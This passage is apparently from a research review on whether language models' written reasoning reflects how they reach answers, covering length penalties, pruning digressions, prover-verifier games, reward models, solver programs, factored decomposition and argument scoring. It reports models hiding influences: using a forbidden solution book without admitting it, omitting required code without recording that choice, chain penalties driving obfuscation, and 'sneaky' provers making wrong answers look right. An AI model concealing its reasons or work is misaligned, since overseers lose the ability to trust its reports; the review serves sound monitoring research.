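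Arora and Zanette reported the opposite, that the penalty made chains less faithful. The forum post attributes the disagreement mainly to scoring. Arora and Zanette searched the chains for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", while the post used a judge model that counted a chain only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. The judge would therefore reject a chain that says "the professor thinks it's C, but I should reason independently", even though it passes the keyword search. With a mention-based score and the hint moved to match the earlier prompts, the post's experiments reproduced nearly all of Arora and Zanette's figures. Length pressure could therefore remove passing mentions of a hint while making models more likely to cite it as a reason.

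This still leaves a conflict with the medical results, because the scoring in that test also required the chain to treat the cue as a reason. The amount of compression doesn't explain the conflict, since the post's most compressed Qwen3-4B wrote only about 15% as much as the original. The experiments used different rewards and cues, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. Until someone does, we can't treat a good result with one kind of length pressure as evidence that another kind is safe.

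### Larger models and longer tasks

All of these training comparisons used small models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, froze the original weights, and trained only a small set of added weights called an adapter. Training a whole model for longer could change its reasoning more deeply. Their training also covered only maths, where answers are checked against a key, so there is little reason for a chain to mention outside influences.

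*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports a compression experiment on a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. A judge model rated each chain from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and whether a person could follow it. The combined score on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions, fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps of training for shorter chains and to 3.48 after 200. It fell less on competition maths and general knowledge. The losses were modest but grew as training continued. The judge only read the text, so the ratings don't measure whether the answers depended on the chains.

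None of these experiments covers the long tasks that companies now give to AI agents, such as working through a large codebase with many tools. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to use a benchmark in which an agent pursues a hidden goal alongside its assigned task, but in early trials even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough for the results to be meaningful.

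The forum post gives a small example of what could go wrong in such work. The pair asked Qwen3-4B to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. After training with the length penalty, the model often made the change correctly and then stopped, leaving out the later functions. When the pair rearranged the code so that a later function also needed a change, performance recovered fully, so the model seems to have skipped only the copying. A judge model that read the chains couldn't tell which responses would be incomplete, because the model hadn't written down its decision to stop early.

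## Does removing digressions make a chain more faithful?

Length rewards depend on token count, so a model can earn them without making its chain more focused. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two responses to the sum 147 + 264 + 189 + 200. One uses 242 tokens and splits the work into 13 small steps, most of which move the sum forward. The other uses 348 tokens but only six steps. It reaches 800 in the third step and spends the last three checking that total. Neither the token count nor the step count shows how much of the text is needed to reach the answer.

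Among correct responses to the same problem, the one with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps only 34% of the time. Training a model to write shorter responses can even increase the number of steps. When Pan and colleagues applied a shortening method from Kimi k1.5 to a 7-billion-parameter model, the average length of its correct responses to problems from the 2024 AIME fell from 7,346 tokens to 6,144, but the average number of steps rose from 253 to 306.

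*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured focus more directly. It used GPT-5 to split each chain into steps, link the steps in a graph, and find the shortest route through the chain from which the answer still follows. Across 21 models, the average share of steps outside that route ranged from 33% for Gemini 3 Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max, and was 78% for DeepSeek-R1. Google returns only summaries of Gemini's chains, which may partly explain its low figure.

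To check the method, the team had GPT-5 tidy the wording of the shortest routes, hid the final answers, and gave the text back to the models that had written the chains. The models gave the same answer about 95% of the time. The shortest route is therefore usually enough to reach the answer, but this doesn't show that the model used it the first time.

### Measuring what each step depends on

Liu and colleagues combine a measurement of the model's behaviour with their graph, in which arrows run from earlier steps to the later steps they support.

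One of their problems gives the rule f(x) + f(2x) + f(2 − x) + f(x + 1) = x and asks for f(0). A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered in five steps:

1. Put x = 0, which gives 2f(0) + f(1) + f(2) = 0.
2. Put x = 1, which gives 2f(1) + 2f(2) = 1.
3. Put x = 2, which gives an equation containing f(3) and f(4).
4. Put x = −1, which gives an equation containing f(−1) and f(−2).
5. Combine steps 1 and 2 to get f(0) = −1/4.

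Steps 3 and 4 are off-path, because step 5 doesn't need them and so no arrows lead from them to the answer.

The graph shows what supports what on the page. To find out what the model relies on, the researchers have it predict the text of each step again, token by token, from three different contexts: the question with all the earlier steps, the question with only the supporting steps, and the question alone. They then compare the predictions:

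unexplained dependence = change in the predictions when the other earlier steps are removed

explained dependence = further change when the supporting steps are removed too

They measure each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart, and add up the results for all the tokens in the step. After doing this for every step and for the final answer, they calculate two scores for the whole chain:

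unfaithfulness = unexplained dependence ÷ total dependence

inefficiency = dependence of the off-path steps ÷ total dependence

Inefficiency is therefore different from length. Even a long off-path step adds little to inefficiency if the model would have written it from the question alone, while a short one adds a lot if it draws heavily on earlier text. In the f(0) response, steps 3 and 4 account for 28% of the tokens and 32% of the dependence. If a step that leads to the answer relies on an off-path step, that reliance counts as unexplained dependence.

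The unfaithfulness score measures only part of faithfulness. All three contexts include the question, so the score doesn't measure the influence of anything the model takes straight from the prompt, such as the maths teacher's remark that determines model B's answer. If each line of B's arithmetic depends on the lines that support it, the chain could score well even though the arithmetic didn't determine the answer.

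The score can also penalise an accurate record of a search. A model may try x = 1 because it has just tried x = 0, but the equation for x = 1 doesn't follow from the equation for x = 0. The graph therefore has no arrow between them, and the score counts any influence of the first attempt on the second as unexplained, even though a reader can see the order of the attempts.

### Deleting off-path steps from a finished chain

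Suppose a chain has 10 units of dependence. Six belong to steps on the path to the answer, and two of those six are unexplained. The other four are off the path, and all are explained. Unfaithfulness, the unexplained share, is 20%, and inefficiency, the off-path share, is 40%. If an editor deletes the off-path steps, inefficiency falls to zero, but unfaithfulness rises to 33% because two of the remaining six units are unexplained.

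A different division of the 10 units gives the opposite result:

| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained, on the path | 2 | 1 |
| Explained, on the path | 4 | 5 |
| Unexplained, off the path | 0 | 3 |
| Explained, off the path | 4 | 1 |
| Unfaithfulness before deletion | 20% | 40% |
| Unfaithfulness after deletion | 33% | 17% |

Deleting digressions raises the score if they were better explained than the rest of the chain and lowers it if they were worse explained. The f(0) response resembles chain 2. No earlier step supports step 3 or step 4, so all of their dependence is unexplained. Cutting them would lower the score if the other figures stayed the same.

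This calculation describes an edit to the text made after the model has produced its answer, so deleting lines can't change how the model reached it. If the deleted steps influenced what came next, the edited text may score lower and still be a less accurate record of that process.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found signs that abandoned approaches influence the reasoning that follows them. They took 80 chains by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-OSS-120B that had ended in wrong answers to competition maths problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where each chain began an approach that the model later abandoned. The researchers cut the chain off after this failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times, then did the same with the branch removed. Removing it raised the share of correct answers by 8 to 14 percentage points. For the last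 failed branch in R1's chains, the share rose from 9.7% to 23.8%.

Some of this gain probably arises because the team chose only chains that had gone wrong, so restarting from an earlier point should help even if the branch has no lasting influence. A third version of the test is less open to this objection because it restarted from the same early point but added a short summary of the branch. For the first failed branch in GPT-OSS's chains, the model was right 36.4% of the time with no trace of the branch, 29.5% with the summary, and 28.1% with the full branch. Even a brief mention seems to have affected what the model did next. For R1, however, accuracy with the summary was nearly as high as with the branch completely removed.

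Feng and colleagues didn't test faithfulness themselves. They assumed that the chain reflects the model's reasoning and studied which chains succeed.

Retraining differs from editing because it can change what the model relies on. A model that has learned not to write the digression can't rely on it later in the chain. It might rely more on the steps that support its conclusion, as a tidy chain implies, or it might rely more on the prompt and on work it never writes down. We can't predict which will happen from the arithmetic in the table.

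### Hidden hints and requests for focus

Before training any models, Liu and colleagues checked whether influences that the chain conceals affect their scores. They gave the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model private information and told it not to mention this in its response. The problems came from MATH, the harder Omni-MATH-2, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

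In one version, the private information was that an expert agreed with the model's previous answer. The unfaithfulness score for the final answer alone rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, from 2.9% to 6.2% on Omni-MATH-2 and from 5.5% to 7.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while the score for the whole chain fell slightly on all three. A developer who tracked only the whole-chain score would therefore have missed the influence of a hidden answer, which is what most hint tests plant.

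The answer's score probably rose because the model depended less on its supporting steps once the prompt contained the answer. In one example, the model found the area of a circle in four steps, and its working was almost the same with and without the expert's endorsement. The answer's score rose from almost zero to 12.5%. Because the answer didn't change, an ordinary hint test would have excluded this case, and there is no independent proof that the model used the endorsement.

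In another version, the private information was an outline of the steps from the model's earlier response. This time the whole-chain score rose, from 17.7% to 18.9% on MATH and from 26.0% to 32.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In a third version, the expert called the earlier answer wrong, and the researchers kept only the cases where the model changed it. Both scores rose on all three sets, but the whole-chain increase on MATH was 0.1 points, far smaller than the margin of error.

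The researchers tested the inefficiency score by telling the model to avoid digressions, repeated calculations and alternative derivations that it didn't need. The score fell to 50% of its original value on MATH, 62% on Omni-MATH-2 and 31% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. When they asked the model to expand on its off-path steps, the score rose to between 104% and 136% of its original value.

These figures probably overstate the effect of asking for focus because the comparison included only questions where the model's original response had off-path steps. On MATH, inefficiency averaged 35.6% for those responses but 8.4% across all original responses. If researchers select the responses with the most digressions, a second attempt at the same questions will tend to have fewer, whatever the prompt. The effect also varied between problems. On the f(0) problem, the model followed the instruction by writing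 less, but it still made both unnecessary substitutions, and inefficiency fell only from 32% to 29%.

Asking for focus may have less effect on reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reports that the frontier models it tested followed instructions about their chains, such as using only lowercase letters, between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

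### Focus and correct answers

Neither whole-chain unfaithfulness nor inefficiency reliably indicated whether an answer was correct. Liu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that wrong answers are equally likely to score higher or lower than right ones. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the figure for whole-chain unfaithfulness was 0.19 on MATH and −0.18 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the direction of the relationship depended on the question set. The figures for inefficiency were between 0.02 and 0.08. The unfaithfulness of the final answer was a better guide to the model's uncertainty, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and question sets.

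The team also removed every off-path step from finished chains and had the models write their answers again. In eight of ten combinations of model and question set, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The largest change was a drop of 3.3 percentage points.

This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' gains from removing failed branches. In all ten reasoning models they tested, chains with a larger share of steps in failed branches were also more often wrong. But their models had to keep reasoning after the edit, so a bad idea in the text could still mislead them. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the remaining steps already contained the working that led to the answer, and the model only had to write the last line. A digression can therefore have a large effect on the answer while the model is still searching for a solution, but very little once it has found one.

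### Training on chains without digressions

Liu and colleagues tested whether training could improve the scores, using rejection sampling fine-tuning. In this method, a model writes one response to each training problem, and the researchers train it to imitate only the responses with correct answers. They compared the standard method with three variations.

For efficiency training, they deleted the off-path steps from the correct responses before training on them. For faithfulness training, they kept the full responses but changed what the model learned to predict:

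objective = (1 − α) × log-probability of each step given all earlier steps + α × log-probability given only its supporting steps

The second term rewards the model when it can write a step from its stated support alone. The weight α was very small, between 0.0005 and 0.005. Joint training applied the same objective to the shortened responses.

These are the results on MATH for two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. A dash means that the comparison didn't include that score:

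| Training | Unfaithfulness, 4B | Inefficiency, 4B | Unfaithfulness, 30B | Inefficiency, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.26% | 13.34% | 19.26% | 6.97% |
| Standard | 19.77% | 16.83% | 19.35% | 9.05% |
| Faithfulness | 19.66% | – | 18.90% | 9.39% |
| Efficiency | – | 10.00% | 19.38% | 4.53% |
| Joint | 18.25% | 11.83% | – | – |

Efficiency training on the 30-billion-parameter model is the most direct test of whether removing digressions makes a chain more faithful. Compared with standard training, it halved inefficiency, from 9.05% to 4.53%. Unfaithfulness barely changed, at 19.35% after standard training and 19.38% after efficiency training, so the model wrote fewer digressions but its chains were no more faithful. Accuracy was 82.1% after efficiency training, compared with 82.6% after standard training and 81.1% before any training.

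The smaller model's results hint at a benefit. Joint training left it with lower unfaithfulness than faithfulness training did, although the two runs in the table used different values of α. The researchers also compared the two methods at matching settings, where they differed only in joint training's use of shortened responses. Across three learning rates and three values of α, joint training did better in eight of the nine settings, usually by one to two points. The model may have learned to rely more on its stated support, or unfaithfulness may have fallen only because there were fewer poorly explained digressions to count, as in chain 2. The team didn't report the smaller model's unfaithfulness after efficiency training alone, which would have helped separate the effect of the deletions from that of the new objective.

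Faithfulness training barely improved the score it targeted. On the smaller model, it lowered unfaithfulness by only 0.11 points compared with standard training, and larger values of α didn't help consistently. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, standard training lowered unfaithfulness from 27.4% to 22.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, and the faithfulness objective lowered it by another 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements were modest.

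All the fine-tuned versions of the smaller model in the table also had higher unfaithfulness than the model had before training. Elsewhere in the MATH results, three fine-tuned versions had lower unfaithfulness than their starting points: the 30-billion-parameter model after faithfulness training (18.90%) and two versions of the smaller model after joint training at a lower learning rate (16.92% and 16.96%). All three improvements were under 0.4 points, while each score has a standard error of about 0.6. On this evidence, the training mostly offset an increase in unfaithfulness that standard fine-tuning had caused.

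Standard training also raised inefficiency in all five reported combinations of model and question set. It selects responses only by whether their answers are correct, so it doesn't discourage digressions that leave the answer correct.

These experiments used one round of training on at most 2,500 problems. The models weren't reasoning models, and they were instructed to write three to ten numbered steps where possible, each with a stated subgoal and result. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 150 steps per chain in the tests by Li, Shi and colleagues, and many of those steps were checks and fresh starts. Pruning chains like those could affect a model's reasoning much more than removing a spare equation or two.

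### Relying on a judge model to draw the graph

Both scores depend on how a judge model identifies which steps support which. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, then gave the same responses to GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judges' agreement was between 0.92 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of arrows. Li, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5 three times on the same chains and found its output 94% consistent, which is weaker evidence because a single model can repeat its own mistakes.

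Finding logical support is easier than finding consequential steps, because the support is supposed to be written in the text. Both people and judge models do badly at finding consequential steps. But judges that agree about logical support can still make the same mistake, and small disagreements can change the measured inefficiency. If a judge drew one extra arrow in the f(0) response, from step 3 to step 5, step 3 would count as leading to the answer and inefficiency would fall from 32% to 18%.

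Changing the judge altered some results. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, the instruction to avoid digressions cut inefficiency on MATH to 72% of its original value instead of 50%. The hidden outline raised whole-chain unfaithfulness on MATH by 1.3 points with DeepSeek's graphs, but by only 0.2 points with GPT-6.1 Terra's, which is within the margin of error.

Requiring each step to have a minimal set of supporting steps causes problems even with a perfect judge. Suppose a model calculates 7 × 13 = 91 twice, by different methods, and then concludes that 91 isn't prime. Either calculation is enough, so the judge has to choose one. The other becomes off-path, and any reliance on it counts as unexplained, even though the agreement between the two may have made the model more confident in its answer. A self-check that finds no error is off-path for the same reason.

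In efficiency training, the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, selected which steps to delete from the training examples and then drew the graphs used to score the trained model. The fall in inefficiency from 9.05% to 4.53% therefore shows that the model learned to leave out steps that DeepSeek labels as digressions. A different judge might find a smaller improvement.

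## Does a well-structured argument tie the answer to its stated reasons?

A judge model draws its graph after the chain is complete, so the graph can show a sound argument that the answer never depended on. Developers who want an AI system to argue well can reward a model for text that readers find clear or convincing, but the model can still reach its answer some other way. Alternatively, they can build a system that computes its verdict from the stated arguments.

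### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to write maths solutions that a much smaller model could check. The large model, the prover, solves grade-school problems with known answers. The small model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training has two parts:

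1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions by the original prover and by provers from earlier rounds.
2. Give the prover a helpful or a sneaky role and train it by reinforcement learning. The helpful prover's task is to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover's task is to write wrong ones that convince it.

The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once stops working. The prover's reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for the same problem and role:

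| Role | Correct, above average | Wrong, above average | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | + margin above average | − margin above average | −1 |
| Sneaky | − margin above average | + margin above average | −1 |

Suppose a wrong solution scores 2 points above average. The sneaky prover gets +2 for it, while the helpful prover gets −2, which is worse than the −1 for an unconvincing solution. Training therefore discourages the helpful prover from making a wrong answer look right.

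The team compared this method with training that rewarded only correct answers. That training produced the most accurate model, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

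After prover-verifier training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those it wrote at the start, but its accuracy had risen only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% with prover-verifier training and 80% with correctness-only training.

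Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution contained the error 5 × 9 = 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and calculated correctly from there, which made the father 75. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed.

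### Why a checkable solution may not be faithful

Kirchner and colleagues treat legibility and explanation as separate properties. A legible solution lets a reader check the answer, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". The reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score for the text, so models A and B would receive the same reward for the same proof about 91, as they would with length rewards.

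The team also suggests having one model reason freely to find the answer and another turn the first model's chain into a proof for people to read. This might avoid the loss of accuracy. It would also avoid training the chain to look good, which Kirchner and colleagues worry could lead a model to hide its intent.

Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They trained a solver only to get grade-school problems right, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single prover trained by a method similar to the original was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of this gap may have arisen because the single prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test the translations on people, but observed that the text generally became shorter and more structured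 as training went on.

They report that 99.8% of the translations were "faithful", meaning only that each ended with the same answer as the solver's solution. A translator could discard the solver's whole method, write a neater one and still count as faithful. For example, it could support model B's answer about 91 with a factorisation that B never used. The proof would be useful because it would let a reader confirm that 91 isn't prime, but as an account of B's reasoning it would be a post-hoc rationalisation by another model.

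### Reward models that favour plausible explanations

Many developers train models with a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) review research on these scores and describe a "faithfulness bias", in which the reward model favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. A reward model is given only the text, so it can't distinguish an honest account from a rationalisation that reads equally well. Pan, Liang and Lin think other biases, such as a preference for long answers, are easier to fix because developers can at least refine the score.

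In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the book's solutions. They had the model write up to 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2% with one response to 93.6% with 16, while the share of responses that disclosed using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

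The test had only 254 problems, so the fall in admissions is from about seven responses to four. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that the model used the book more, because a reward model that picks correct responses raises accuracy anyway. When the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, accuracy was 18.8 percentage points lower with one response and 15.0 points lower with 16. The book's contribution shrank slightly but was still large and almost entirely unacknowledged.

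A second test gives clearer evidence that selection can increase a hidden influence. The model had to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence without relying on stereotypes. With one response, it made the stereotypical choice 7.6 percentage points more often when the sentence named a profession than when it used a neutral word such as "person". When the response was selected from 16, the difference was 20.9 points. Acknowledgements also rose, from 23.3% to 30.3%, but this increase was only about half as large as the increase in the profession's influence.

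These results are partly explained by the reward model, which gave high scores to correct maths answers that didn't mention the book and lower scores to those that disclosed its use. A model can therefore score higher by using the book without disclosing it. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by also giving the reward model evidence of whether the forbidden material had changed the answer.

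Direct penalties on the chain carry a similar risk. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalising unwanted content in reasoning can remove that content from the text without ending the behaviour.

### Turning the reasoning into a program

None of these rewards forces the model to use what it writes. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead give the final calculation to a solver, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules. The model breaks a question into simpler parts in English and translates each part into a formal language, such as Python or a language for planning problems. The solver then runs the translation and returns the answer.

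For the question about 91, the model might write a program that checks whether any whole number from 2 to 9 divides 91 evenly. The solver would find that 7 does and output that 91 isn't prime. The teacher's remark could change this answer only if it influenced the program the model wrote.

Lyu and colleagues report that the method did better than ordinary chains of thought on nine of ten benchmarks. Replacing the model's own calculation therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least on problems that can be written as code.

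*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar design for logic problems, describes the reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. This condition confuses faithfulness with correctness. If the model types 97 instead of 91, the solver will answer "prime", which is wrong for the user's question, but the program still shows exactly where the answer came from.

The guarantee also holds for a program that contains no argument. If the teacher's opinion has already determined the model's answer, the model could write a single line that makes the solver print "not prime". The answer would follow from the program, but a reader could see that the program gives no reason for it. It would be harder to notice if, on a medical question, the model left out a rule that points to an answer the user dislikes, because the remaining program could look reasonable. Lyu and colleagues'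 project page lists making the translation interpretable as a remaining challenge.

Solvers have practical limits too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a small translation error can badly distort the result, that translation can lose information the solver needs, and that the search for an answer can grow exponentially with the problem's complexity. Some systems generate several translations and take the most common answer. This guards against isolated errors, but the translations that lead to that answer may each give a different reason for it.

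*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) introduces a softer form of logic to handle faulty translations and questions that have no unique answer. The method can also turn the formal steps into concise English reasoning chains for use as training data. A model trained on those chains might learn to write like a solver, but nothing would guarantee that its answers came from the written steps, because no solver would be computing the answers.

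### Answering subquestions separately

Many questions don't translate well into code. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes factored decomposition, a method that keeps the reasoning in English but limits the context the model gets at each stage. The model writes a list of simpler subquestions, then answers each one in a fresh context that doesn't contain the original question. It can use these answers to write more subquestions. Finally, it uses the collected answers to respond to the original question.

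One of the questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model breaks this into questions about when each band formed, and its answers are 1996 and 2004. If the user had suggested a wrong answer to the original question, that suggestion wouldn't be in the model's input when it answered the questions about dates.

The team compared factored decomposition with an ordinary chain and with one in which the model wrote the subquestions and answers one after another in a single context. They tested a chat model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 questions from four sets. They took the inserted-mistake test from Lanham and colleagues' experiments.

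| Measure | Ordinary chain | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column is the most useful for judging whether structure is enough. Splitting the reasoning into subquestions tripled the share of answers that changed after an inserted mistake, so the model relied more on its text. But the user's suggestion also reduced accuracy more than it did with an ordinary chain. Both results make sense if the suggestion shaped the subanswers and the model then relied on them. Hiding the original question while the model answered the subquestions prevented much of the accuracy loss.

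The method didn't prevent all of it, since accuracy still fell by 9.2 points. The model sees the original question when it writes the subquestions and again when it combines the answers, so it can still ask leading subquestions or ignore answers that don't fit. Some subquestions also failed because they made no sense without their context, which may partly explain the lower overall accuracy.

Resisting a suggestion isn't quite the same as being faithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat the lost accuracy as a sign of unfaithfulness because they never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning. If the model had followed the suggestion and mentioned it, accuracy would still have dropped, but the reasoning would have been faithful. In another test, the correct option in every worked example was A, and none of the three methods lost more than three points of accuracy. The benefit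 of separate contexts therefore depends on the kind of influence.

### Computing a verdict from arguments

Factored decomposition leaves the final decision to the model. Argumentative language models leave it to a formula, as a solver-based system does, but they are designed for claims that have reasons on both sides. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, presented the method at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It has three stages:

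1. The model writes a short argument for the claim and another against it. It can then write arguments for and against each of those.
2. The model gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1 for how valid it is and how well it supports or attacks its target. The claim gets a base score too, which can be a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
3. A fixed rule combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. The system answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and otherwise "false".

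Researchers had already developed such rules for formal debates. Freedman and colleagues mainly use one called DF-QuAD. It first combines all the supporters of a claim into one number, and does the same for the attackers:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − first strength) × (1 − second strength) × …

With a single argument, this is just the strength of that argument, and with none it is zero. The rule then moves the claim's base score up or down:

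if support is stronger: final strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)

if attack is stronger: final strength = base − base × (attack − support)

If the two sides are equal, the base score doesn't change. Suppose the claim starts at 0.5, with one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.4. The final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 0.7, so the verdict is "true". If the two scores were swapped, the final strength would be 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3, and the verdict would be "false".

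The same calculation applies when arguments support or attack other arguments. If an argument with strength 0.5 attacks the attacker at 0.4, the attacker's strength falls to 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The claim's strength then rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.8. The verdict is calculated from this graph, unlike the graph that a judge model draws from a finished chain.

A user can therefore dispute the verdict by changing the graph. In one of the paper's examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because the model had given a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising one on the other side never increases it. This guarantee allows some changes to have no effect. For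 example, if one attacker already has a strength of 1, adding another makes no difference. A different rule satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Freedman and colleagues report that the method is about as accurate as chain of thought, but this depends on the claim's base score. These are some of their figures for systems with one supporter and one attacker. The claims come from questions about common misconceptions, questions that need several facts, and medical exam questions. Half of the claims in each set are true. "Confidence alone" means the model estimated how likely the claim was to be true without using arguments.

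| Model and claims | Chain of thought | Confidence alone | Arguments, neutral base score | Arguments, estimated base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, misconceptions | 74% | 73% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, several facts | 72% | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, medical | 67% | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several facts | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
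| GPT-4o mini, medical | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

With a neutral base score, the verdict depends only on the arguments, and accuracy is 5 to 16 points below chain of thought. With an estimated base score, accuracy is almost the same as with confidence alone, and for GPT-3.5-turbo the rounded figures are identical. The arguments helped some other models more, for example raising Mixtral's accuracy on the misconceptions from 77% with confidence alone to 81%.

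The formula shows why the arguments often make so little difference. If the model gives the claim a base score of 0.9, the attack has to outweigh the support by more than 0.44 to bring the claim below 0.5. The verdict still follows from the graph, but in most of these rows the system seems to get its accuracy mainly from the base score, for which the model states no reason.

Later work has extended the method. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models, and *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) deals most directly with the base-score problem. Its system learns to generate and score arguments, always gives the claim a base score of 0.5, and can return "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false". Because the base score is fixed, the model's own rating of the claim can't enter the formula directly,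 though it can still influence the scores the model gives the arguments.

### What remains unexplained

Suppose a system like this has to judge the claim "91 is prime", and the context includes the teacher's opinion that 91 isn't prime. The model writes "7 × 13 = 91" as the attacker and scores it 0.9, then writes "2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91" as the supporter and scores it 0.3. The final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.2, so the verdict is "false".

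Now suppose the teacher says 91 is prime, and the model writes the same two arguments but scores the attacker 0.2 and the supporter 0.8. The final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the verdict is "true". Anyone can check that each verdict follows from its graph, but the teacher's answer determined both verdicts and appears in neither graph.

The guarantee covers only the path from the arguments and scores to the verdict. The model still produces the arguments and scores in its hidden states, and it can misstate or omit its reasons for them just as it can for an ordinary answer. Adding arguments doesn't solve this. With two levels of arguments and a neutral claim, the model has to supply six unexplained base scores instead of two.

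Developers can limit some influences by controlling what the model sees, as factored decomposition does. The scoring prompt that Freedman and colleagues use contains one argument and the statement it supports or attacks. A remark in the user's message can't affect the score directly unless it appears in one of those two texts. But hiding the remark doesn't remove biases that the model learned in training.

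The fixed rule does make hidden influences easier to look for. Researchers could keep the two arguments about 91 the same, change only the teacher's opinion, and ask the model to score the arguments again. If the score for "7 × 13 = 91" fell from 0.9 to 0.2, they would know that the teacher's opinion had affected it, and they could use the formula to calculate how much that changed the verdict.

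## Can a model be trained to answer through its written reasoning?

A solver or a fixed rule can compute an answer from stated reasons, but only when someone can turn the question into code or a small set of arguments. For other questions, the model has to produce the answer itself, and it might not use its written reasoning to do so. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for using its written reasoning, but the model might still learn to use it because writing out the reasoning often leads to more correct answers.

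### What rewarding correct answers does to the chain

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers or finding the shortest path through a maze-like map. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each task separately and scored its reasoning chains on two measures before and after training.

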